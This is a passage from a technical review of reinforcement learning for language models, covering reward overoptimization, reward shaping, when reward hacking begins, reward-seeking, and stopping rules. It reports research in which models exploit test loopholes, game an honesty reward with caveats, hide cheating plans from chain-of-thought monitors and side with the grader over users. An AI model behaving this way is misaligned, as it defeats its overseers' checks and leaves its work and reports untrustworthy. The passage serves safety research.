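| Reward model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Off | 45.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 39.3% |
| 2B | On | 45.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| 8B | Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| 8B | On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

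Without the controller, the win rate peaked in the second epoch and then fell by 9.4 points with the smaller reward model and 8.1 with the larger one. Both policies still finished far above the original model's 22.6%. With the controller, the win rate stayed within about a point of its peak.

The decline is consistent with overoptimization. With the 8B reward model, drift rose from 0.04 in the second epoch to 0.27 in the fifth. Longer answers probably don't explain the early part of the decline, since average length rose only from 1,718 to 1,742 between the first and third epochs. But Umer and colleagues give no proxy scores for these runs, so overfitting to repeated prompts or a bias in the training method could have contributed.

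It is also unclear how the controller achieved its effect. By the end of the third epoch, the uncontrolled runs had reached drifts of only 0.11 and 0.18, below the 0.20 threshold, yet the controlled runs were already ahead by about four points. Even a threshold of 0.40 gave the 8B run a lead of 2.8 points. Drift may have crossed the threshold briefly and fallen back, but the published end-of-epoch values can't confirm this. The experiments also don't separate the benefit of reweighting the dimensions from that of a stronger KL penalty.

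Some of the differences may be due to chance, because the table has one run per condition. In the second epoch, the controlled 8B run was two points behind, although drift was too low for the controller to have had much effect. The final gaps of 8.7 and 10.9 points are much larger.

### An accurate reward model with a flat signal

A more accurate reward model would be less likely to rank outputs wrongly, but even a perfectly accurate one gives almost no gradient if its scores for the policy's outputs barely differ.

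*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to increase the true reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the proxy score's initial variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times higher. The theorem assumes exact gradients and no advantage normalization.

The accompanying experiments used scores from the reward model ArmoRM as the true quality of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy's answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models on different mixtures of answers. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate proxy with low variance. True quality rose much more slowly with this proxy than with proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly.

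Across the reward models, the gain in true quality after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with score variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The negative correlation partly reflects the deliberately compressed proxy. Variance and accuracy together predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised true quality faster than training on ArmoRM's own scores, because the proxy's scores varied more. With longer training, true quality under a proxy levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. High variance therefore speeds up both the early gain and any later decline.

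Normalization could restore the strength of a flat signal, but with a noisy reward model it would mostly amplify errors.

### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to outputs the reward model can judge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that its success depends on how rare extreme errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Very large values are much rarer in a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal.

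Suppose a policy produces outputs with proxy scores above t just often enough to add about 1 to its average score, which requires a probability of 1/t. If the reference policy produces them with probability q, the change costs roughly

(1/t) · log((1/t)/q)

in KL. The exact costs for three kinds of tail are:

| Score threshold t | Required probability | Heavy tail, q = t⁻³ | Exponential tail, q = e⁻ᵗ | Normal tail |
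|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.68 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 | 500 |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to raise the average proxy score by a given amount approaches zero as the scores become more extreme. A policy can therefore reach any average proxy score within any KL limit, however small. If the extreme scores come from errors, the rare high-scoring outputs need not be good, and the other outputs are almost unchanged, so average quality may be no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

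With light tails, extreme errors require too much KL divergence. If true quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, the way to raise the proxy score with the least KL divergence is partly to raise true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, if true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies with a low KL exist, but not that training will find one. In the last row of the table, the reference policy produces a suitable output once in a billion samples, so a run of 100 million outputs would probably not produce one unless training first made such outputs more common.

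Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in two open reward models. For example, the scores that the Starling 7B reward model gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 while raising the average score by only about 0.02.

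Light-tailed errors can still cause a decline if they depend on quality, which is how Kwa and colleagues explain Gao's curves. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and only outputs within one standard deviation of average quality have errors. Those errors are normally distributed with a variance of 4, and they average zero at every level of quality. Moderately high scores can still indicate good outputs, but extremely high scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

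### Bounded rewards

A bounded reward prevents a few extreme scores from dominating the average. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose *Preference as Reward* (PAR), which subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and applies a sigmoid:

r_PAR = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

Raising r from r_ref to one point above it increases the PAR reward by 0.23, while raising it from five points above r_ref to six adds only 0.004. PAR is designed to saturate so that the signal fades where the reward model is least reliable.

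Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch. They then had DeepSeek-V3 compare its AlpacaEval answers with those of the starting model, again adjusting for length:

| Reward | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Standardized with the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
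| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Weight-averaged reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

During training with the unshaped reward, the proxy score kept rising while the win rate fell. Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the running mean, so they rise along with the policy's scores.

PAR helped less under GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute much of its benefit to keeping PPO's value model stable, and GRPO has no value model. Group normalization may also explain the smaller benefit. If all the answers in a group score five to six points above the reference answer, PAR shrinks their differences to at most 0.004, but dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the advantages back to their usual size.

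Bounding a reward can also remove real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to distinguish very large gains or losses from moderate ones if the rewards for both were similar.

### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble combines several reward models so that their individual errors partly cancel. If each model's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average of n models has variance

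s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%. If all the models learned from the same data that longer answers are better, averaging them doesn't correct that error. Fu and colleagues cite work by Coste and by Eisenstein in which ensembles reduced overoptimization but correlated errors could persist.

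The weight-averaged entry in the table comes from WARM, which averages the parameters of several reward models into one and so takes less compute to run than an ensemble. It prevented the collapse that occurred with the unshaped reward but finished ten points behind PAR. Since WARM changes the reward model and PAR changes only its output, developers could combine them.

Ensembles may also help when the reward signal is flat. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* points out that a set of outputs is less likely to get nearly equal scores from every model in an ensemble than from a single reward model.

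### Telling the causes apart in a training log

Noise, a bias in the training method and a misleading proxy can all lower true quality late in a run. The log must include a measure of quality that is independent of the proxy, such as regular human ratings of new outputs. These checks help identify the cause:

| Check | Noise | Bias in the method | Misleading proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score on new outputs | Roughly flat | Flat or falling | Rising |
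| Correlation between proxy score and independent rating | Near zero | Can have any value | Negative |
| Repeated runs with different seeds | Spread in different directions | Change in the same direction | Usually change in the same direction |
| Shuffling the advantages within each group | Drift continues | Change usually continues | Systematic change stops |
| Changing normalization, clipping or the sampler | Changes the amount of drift | Can stop or reverse the change | Mainly changes its speed |

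Checking the first two rows requires only the log and some extra ratings. If the proxy score rises while quality falls, the proxy is probably misleading, as in Fu and colleagues' unshaped run. If both fall together, the proxy is still detecting the damage, so the cause is more likely instability or a bias in the method.

The correlation between proxy score and true quality can reveal a problem before the average ratings have clearly fallen. Developers should calculate it among answers to the same prompt, since GRPO compares answers that way. In the late-training example above, the correlation is only −0.12. It would take about 260 independently rated answers to put this estimate two standard errors below zero, and more if the ratings are noisy. The rater must not share the proxy's errors, because if both favour long answers, the correlation can look positive while quality falls.

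The other checks require new runs from a saved checkpoint. Shuffling keeps the advantages the same size but breaks their connection to the content of the answers. It can also remove some method biases. For example, the bias from dividing by answer length depends on right and wrong answers having different lengths.

The KL curve doesn't show which of the three processes is the cause, because all of them move the policy away from its starting point. KL can also rise in a healthy run. Lambert shows a GRPO run of OLMo 2 7B without a KL penalty in which KL rose and then fluctuated while the verifiable reward kept increasing.

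## When reward hacking begins

In RLHF, overoptimization usually builds up from many small scoring errors. A program that checks answers or runs tests can instead have a loophole that lets a policy earn full marks without a correct solution. A policy that uses such a loophole is *reward hacking*, and in some runs this behaviour goes from almost absent to dominant. One explanation is that once the policy solves most of its problems, it can gain little more reward from correct solutions, so training favours whatever else still increases reward.

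### One exploit in a thousand outputs

Suppose a policy cannot solve a programming problem, but each output has a 0.001 probability of being an exploit that passes the tests. With 16 outputs per problem, about 1.6% of groups contain the exploit (1 − 0.999¹⁶). It is usually the only success in its group, in which case the average reward is 1/16 and the exploit's advantage is 0.94 without normalization and 3.87 with it.

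If an honest solution earns the same reward as the exploit, the exploit's advantage depends on how many of the other 15 outputs are honest solutions:

| Honest solutions among the other 15 | Exploit's advantage | With group normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 3.87 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

The exploit gains nothing over honest work on problems the policy always solves, and gains most on hard problems that honest work almost never solves. As the policy masters the other problems, the hard ones supply a larger share of the gradient. In a batch of 100 problems, suppose the policy can pass ten only by using the exploit. While it solves the other 90 half the time, nearly all of their groups are informative, meaning they contain both successes and failures, and the exploit accounts for the reward differences in only about one informative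 group in 570. When it solves those 90 problems 99.9% of the time, that share rises to about one in ten. Adam then scales up what remains of the gradient.

However, the ten unsolvable problems were there from the start, and the exploit had the same advantage on them. They account for 160 outputs per batch, so the exploit appears in about 15% of batches and has an 80% chance of appearing within the first ten. Saturation could make the exploit spread faster, but the exploit can appear without it.

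### Why the rise looks sudden

A rare exploit can spread for a long time before anyone notices. In a model where a single logit controls the exploit's probability h and honest work never succeeds, h grows at a rate proportional to h²(1 − h)² without normalization. As h rises from 0.1% to 50%, it spends 89% of the time below 1% and only about 1% above 10%.

The curve is less extreme if each update multiplies an output's probability by a factor that depends on its advantage, but the exploit's probability still stays below 10% for about two thirds of the time. In both cases, the hacking rate stays nearly flat and then rises sharply even though the training hasn't changed, so a sudden rise is not evidence that honest reward has just run out.

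*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reported abrupt shifts in agents trained on flawed proxy rewards in simulated tasks such as traffic control. At certain capability thresholds, the agents' behaviour changed qualitatively and their true reward dropped sharply. The paper mainly compared agents of different capability, for example with smaller and larger networks, so it provides little evidence about when hacking starts within a training run.

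### Onset in 325 coding runs

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied when reward hacking begins, using 325 GRPO runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems. One training environment let the policy influence the tests of its own code. The other accepted code that worked only on the examples in the prompt. A successful exploit received the same reward as a correct solution. *SimHack* defines *onset* as the first step at which at least half of the outputs hack, which is well after the first exploit appears.

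The runs produced more than 19.3 million outputs over about 75,000 steps, or roughly 257 per step. At that rate, an exploit with a probability of 0.001 per output would appear about once every four steps.

A policy's hacking rate before training did not determine the onset of reward hacking. Some policies that hacked more often at first took considerably longer to reach the 50% threshold. With the same starting policy, the order of the problems, the number of outputs per problem and the learning rate all changed the timing.

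Reward hacking began earlier when easy problems were presented first than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in the run, where correct solutions are rare and compete only weakly with exploits. Their explanation agrees with the table above, but it depends on the difficulty of the current problems and doesn't require the policy to have exhausted the honest reward in the whole set.

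Sampling more outputs per problem could also make reward hacking begin earlier. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the greater chance of discovering a rare exploit. With 64 outputs per group, the exploit from the earlier example appears in 6.2% of groups, almost four times as many as with 16. The larger group size roughly halves the effect of each appearance on a normalized update, so the expected push towards the exploit about doubles.

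The type of hack that came to dominate is also evidence against neutral drift, which would not systematically favour a rarer behaviour. In the environment with visible examples, many of the outputs that passed only those examples were ordinary incorrect programs. Code written to match the examples was much rarer at first but became dominant. It works on any problem, whereas an incorrect program helps only on the problem where it happens to pass.

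SimHack is a simulator that leaves out the language model. It tracks the probabilities of correct, hacking and other outputs on each problem, draws samples from them, and applies learned rules for how rewarded outputs change behaviour on every problem. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict when hacking would begin under eight unseen training recipes on the larger one. Its predictions of the median onset had an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others.

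The second figure, an error of 23.5%, shows that chance affects the timing. If almost all of the delay were a wait for one lucky event, equally likely at every step, the median of five runs would miss the median of five others by about 95% on average. Runs of limited length would reduce this error, because Deng and colleagues count a run that never reaches onset as reaching it at the last step. Even so, the observed error is low enough to suggest that much of the delay comes from something more regular, such as the gradual spread of exploits already present.

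Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four new orders for the same problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four baseline orders, and honest accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. So the amount of honest reward available in a problem set doesn't determine when hacking begins. But none of these comparisons isolates saturation, because changing the order also changes which problems compete for the policy's updates at each point.

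### Shortcuts that a judge rewards

Some exploits add to a legitimate score instead of replacing it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on scores from another language model, the judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a specific irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a blessing or praise for itself. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, so they could see when the two began to diverge.

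This kind of shortcut increases the reward even on problems the policy has mastered, so saturation should reinforce it more strongly. If 16 answers have the same ordinary score and one also gets the shortcut's bonus, that answer's normalized advantage is 3.87. If the ordinary scores instead vary independently of the bonus, with a standard deviation of 0.3, its average advantage is only about 1.45.

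Six of the eight combinations of task and shortcut led to hacking. Wang and colleagues dated its onset to the step where both the gap between the scores and the frequency of the shortcut among high-scoring answers passed set thresholds. They also used an odds ratio to measure how the shortcut related to answer quality in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means that good answers contained the shortcut more often than poor ones.

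| Task | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset step |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |

The three policies that began hacking earliest were in runs where good and poor answers used the shortcut about equally often. They all began within about 120 steps, which is hard to explain if hacking starts only after a long period of learning the intended task has exhausted the reward signal.

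In the two runs where hacking began latest, the shortcut was much more common in poor answers. Training on quality would have suppressed it at first, then less as differences in quality shrank, so exhaustion could have contributed to the onset of hacking in those two runs. But the six runs used different shortcuts, and the late ones may have been harder to find. Wang and colleagues suggest that the other two combinations never led to hacking because their shortcuts were rare.

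After onset, five of the six policies increased their use of the shortcut by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception had a shortcut that required a strict output format. When asked directly, the untrained model produced this format only 66% of the time, while it managed each of the other shortcuts at least 95% of the time. How quickly a shortcut is adopted therefore also depends on how easily the policy can carry it out.

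The hacking made the model worse at its tasks. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the original model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised this to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

### Hacking in larger training runs

In larger runs, researchers often have to infer from monitoring when reward hacking began. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) found explicit plans to cheat in the reasoning of models being trained on coding tasks. When the researchers also penalized this reasoning, a model could learn to keep cheating without revealing those plans. A monitor that affects the reward can therefore make hacking seem to start later than it did, or seem to stop.

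MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, deliberately made a model more likely to discover exploits. In one version of the experiment, they first trained the model on documents describing certain exploits. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments that were vulnerable to those exploits and had been used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7. The model learned to hack, and its misaligned behaviour on unrelated tests rose sharply at about the same time.

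Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not used these exploits in training, although the environments allowed them. This suggests that knowing about an exploit can matter more than whether honest reward has run out. The comparison isn't clean, because the experiment used only vulnerable environments and removed some safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a reproduction of the experiment outside Anthropic. One of the most misaligned models in the reproduction was Olmo-7b, which the institute had also trained on documents about exploits.

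Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after it noticed signs of reward hacking, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic attributes this to environments whose prompts did mention one. The model also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding many caveats.

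Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that had not yet learned these habits and changed the environments so the model would not relearn them. The habits therefore emerged within about three days of training. Anthropic gives no solve rates for this period, so it is unclear whether honest reward had run out. Developers can also detect hacking long after it begins. Anthropic says it discovered Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack only late in that model's training.

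The same account supports the part of the mechanism about unsolvable tasks. Anthropic found that environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour when they permit cheating or can't be solved without it. In a review that began in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, misconfiguration and broken tasks. If a broken task can only be passed by cheating, honest work has a solve rate of zero from the first step, so the exploit always has the largest advantage in the table.

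### From using exploits to following the grader

A policy can also learn *reward-seeking*, which is more general than any particular exploit. A reward-seeking model represents the process that scores it, called the grader, and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves like a well-intentioned one.

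*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows its grader or another authority, such as its developer. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies differ mainly in ways that match the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, though a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

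One study compared four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law rose between the early and late checkpoints, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and weaker or mixed on the other two.

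In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often two of the checkpoints broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The gap between the two beliefs grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have missed the change.

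Højmark and colleagues found the same link in models that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. On a simple choice of coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version trained to hack shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 to 15 points after such training. Learning specific exploits may make a model respond more to graders' preferences in general.

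These measurements suggest a trend over training, but four checkpoints are too few to rule out a jump between two of them. Other evidence points to gradual change. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal representations increasingly distinguished more hackable environments from less hackable ones as training went on.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It applied the same method and found no comparable increase in reward-seeking.

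Højmark and colleagues followed a frontier model through one long run, while vigji compared the start and end of one stage of Olmo's training. Højmark and colleagues also retrained all the parameters of the o3 checkpoints, whereas vigji trained adapters, small sets of additional parameters. Adapters alone probably don't explain vigji's result, since Højmark and colleagues used them successfully on gpt-oss-120b. Olmo's training may have been too short or offered too few opportunities to benefit from modelling the grader, or the effect may be specific to the o3 run.

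Reinforcement learning can still make Olmo models more aware of being assessed. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, by researchers at Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only by about three weeks of this training. The one trained longer mentioned being evaluated about twice as often. A model can notice a test without trying to please its grader, so this doesn't contradict vigji's result.

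### How to identify the cause of an onset

The start of a particular exploit looks most like a rare discovery followed by strong selection. Neutral drift can affect which exploit appears first and when, but it doesn't explain why a rare and general exploit repeatedly displaces more common ones. Reward-seeking may grow more gradually, but the evidence comes mainly from one model's training run.

Hacking can begin before a policy exhausts the honest reward, but exhaustion could make it begin earlier, either because honest solutions no longer compete with hacks or because unsolvable problems contribute more of the gradient. To test this, researchers could take a policy that solves most of its problems but has not yet begun to hack, and continue training three copies of it. The first copy would keep the same problems. The second would keep the unsolvable problems, but new problems that the policy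 solves about half the time would replace the solved ones. The third would keep the solved problems but not the unsolvable ones. If exhaustion makes hacking begin earlier, the second copy should start hacking later than the first. If unsolvable problems are the main cause, the third should also start later than the first, or never start.

Each version would need many runs with different random seeds. The spread of onset times would also show how much of the delay came from discovering the exploit, because the wait for a rare discovery varies much more between runs than the time an established exploit takes to grow.

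The researchers would have to measure the exploit while it was still rare. If its probability is 0.001, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing none, while 10,000 outputs would contain about ten. They would also need the honest solve rate on each problem, since an average of 90% could mean the policy solves each problem 90% of the time, or that it always solves 90% of the problems and never solves the rest. An exploit gets its full advantage only in the second case.

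## When to stop, and how to restore the signal

When a run stops improving, developers can end it, change the prompts so that rewards differ again, or shrink the updates. The right choice depends on why progress stopped, and the training reward doesn't reveal that. According to *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review, practitioners of reinforcement learning often rely on rules of thumb such as a fixed training budget or a moving average of performance. Other measurements can inform the decision:

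| Measurement | What it requires | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference policy | The reference policy and a preset limit | Total movement | Whether the movement helps |
| Held-out quality | Ratings that don't depend on the proxy | Declining quality | Declines smaller than the rating error |
| Share of groups with equal rewards | Only the training rewards | Vanishing reward differences | Whether the remaining differences are real |
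| Agreement between half-batch gradients | Two separate gradients | Updates that are mostly noise | Whether a consistent direction is the right one |

### A KL budget

To apply a KL budget, developers track the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy and stop when it reaches a preset limit. The limit is hard to choose because one that suits one reward model may be far off for another. In the earlier example of an overoptimization curve, a somewhat better reward model moved the peak from a KL of 20 to 106.

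Harmless drift in style uses up the KL budget, while a serious exploit may hardly affect it. If a policy switches completely to an exploit that had a probability of 0.001, the KL on that prompt is log 1,000, or 6.9. If this happens on 1% of prompts, the average KL rises by only 0.07.

*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested KL-based stopping on language models, but in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher and there is no reward to overoptimize. Over nine runs of Qwen3-4B-Base, it compared stopping once the KL divergence had fallen far enough with stopping at a fixed step. Average accuracy was 33.13% when every run stopped at step 40, and 33.23% when each run was measured at its own peak. The researchers chose step 40 from these same runs and caution that it may not suit other pairs of models.

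The best step to stop at also depends on reward quality. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on clean mathematics data improved until about step 600, while one trained on entirely noisy data peaked around step 200 and then got worse.

### A held-out check

In a held-out check, people or a stronger scorer regularly rate the policy's new outputs on prompts it doesn't train on. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes that platforms running many RLHF jobs stop a job after k consecutive declines and keep the checkpoint from before the declines began.

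*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) includes a run where such a check would have helped. The proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one epoch and to zero after two.

A stopping rule based on a held-out score should stop a run when the score goes too long without improving, as well as when it declines. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero throughout, so a rule that waited for a decline would not have stopped the run.

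*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some theoretical support for stopping when true reward starts to fall. It proves that, under certain conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as optimization of the proxy gets stronger, so once true reward has risen and begun to fall, further optimization won't raise it again. But the theorem covers policies that vary along a single parameter, and a training run with noise or changing prompts need not follow such a path.

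Noise can also trigger the rule. If quality is constant and the rating errors are independent, any k + 1 consecutive ratings form an unbroken decline with probability 1/(k + 1)!. Over 50 evaluations, the rule would stop the run about 83% of the time with k = 3 and about 5% of the time with k = 5. A larger k delays the response to a real decline, and one lucky rating resets the count.

### Choosing a checkpoint on 30 questions

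Many mathematics benchmarks are small. If a policy answers each of 30 questions once and gets half of them right, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points. Sampling k answers to each of n questions gives a score with variance

(Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/k) / n,

where p is the solve rate, which differs between questions. More answers reduce only the second term. If p has a standard deviation of 0.35 across questions, going from one answer to 32 lowers the standard error from 9.1 to 6.5 points. No number of answers can bring it below 6.4.

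Checkpoints tested on the same questions share much of this error, which makes comparisons between them more precise. But choosing the highest of many noisy scores introduces a bias. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good. With one answer per question, the highest-scoring one will on average score about 12 points above its true level on those questions. With 32 answers per question, the excess is still about 2 points. Even with repeated sampling, developers can't tell whether a checkpoint is better in general or just suits these 30 questions. Testing the chosen checkpoint on different questions removes the selection bias.

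This matters when reading published comparisons. In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, for example, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained each algorithm for 200 steps and reported the accuracy of its best checkpoint. If they chose the checkpoints using the same benchmarks, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

### The share of groups with equal rewards

Developers can use the rewards they already have to calculate the share of outputs in groups where every reward is the same. They should count all-right and all-wrong groups separately, because a solve rate of 2% produces as many of these groups as one of 98%. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) found that the combined share rose from roughly 60% to over 80% during a GRPO run on a language model.

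The gradient tends to be clearer when a larger share of groups has unequal rewards. In *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026), the squared length of GRPO's expected gradient, divided by the variance of the estimate, is roughly proportional to that share. This ratio also depends on how widely the rewards in those groups vary. With groups of eight, the formula gives a ratio about 13 times lower at a solve rate of 98% than at 50%, so a batch would need about 13 times as many groups to compensate.

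The share can't show whether the remaining differences are real or only scoring errors. It is also little use with reward models, which rarely give exactly equal scores. Developers would instead have to compare the spread of scores within each group against the reward model's noise.

### Agreement between two halves of a batch

Gradients themselves can help distinguish a signal from noise. Developers split a batch's prompts at random into two halves and compute the average gradient of each, g_A and g_B. (All answers to a prompt must stay in the same half because they share a baseline.) Both gradients equal the expected gradient μ plus independent noise, so

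E[g_A · g_B] = |μ|².

The squared length of either gradient includes noise as well as signal. Dividing the inner product of the two gradients by the product of their lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is near 1 when the gradients point in nearly the same direction and near 0 when noise dominates.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) used this inner product to measure gradient noise in language-model agents, though not to decide when to stop. At updates 25, 88 and 150, it computed gradients on the same 256 prompts. The squared size of the average update was less than 0.1% of the average squared size of a single update. Averaging 1,000 independent updates would at best have made the signal about as large as the noise.

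A low cosine therefore doesn't prove that training is finished. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO at different batch sizes. From 64 to 1,024 prompts per batch, the length of the gradient fell almost in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size, as it would if the gradient were pure noise, even though the model was still learning. The decline slowed only in the largest batches, where doubling from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied the length by 0.823 instead of the 0.707 expected from noise.

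These figures imply that the signal would match the noise at very roughly 3,700 prompts. Even in a healthy run, the two halves of an ordinary 128-prompt batch would then have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so developers would need to average the comparison over many batches.

*SPEED-RL* (2025) shows that a single update brings negligible expected improvement when the signal-to-noise ratio approaches zero, but many such updates can still add up. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) distinguishes the ratio for each parameter from the ratio pooled over the whole gradient. The pooled ratio can be low even when a few parameters still have a clear direction.

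Researchers have proposed gradient-based stopping rules for supervised training. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, stop when

1 − (m/D) · Σ g_k² / v_k > 0,

where m is the batch size, D is the number of parameters, g_k is the batch gradient of parameter k, and v_k is the variance of that gradient across individual examples. The condition holds when the squared gradients are, on average, smaller than noise alone would make them. The experiments used regression and small neural networks.

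Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, compared several such rules. On handwritten digits with half the labels randomized, stopping by cosine similarity gave a test error of 35.7%, compared with 25.7% without early stopping and 17.9% with cross-validation. Their preferred measure, the distance between two gradients, consistently did better than cross-validation. It may not transfer to GRPO, where the distance can shrink because fewer groups produce a gradient.

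Half-batch agreement also can't detect a misleading proxy. If the reward model consistently prefers longer answers, both halves of the batch will push the policy towards longer answers.

### Karwowski's stopping rule

If developers can put an upper bound on how far the proxy differs from the true reward, they can derive a stopping rule with a guarantee. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) derives one for environments with finitely many states and actions. It describes a policy by its *occupancy measure* η, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The policy's expected total reward is η · R, where R lists the reward for each action in each state.

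The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-faced shape whose corners are deterministic policies. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction raises both.

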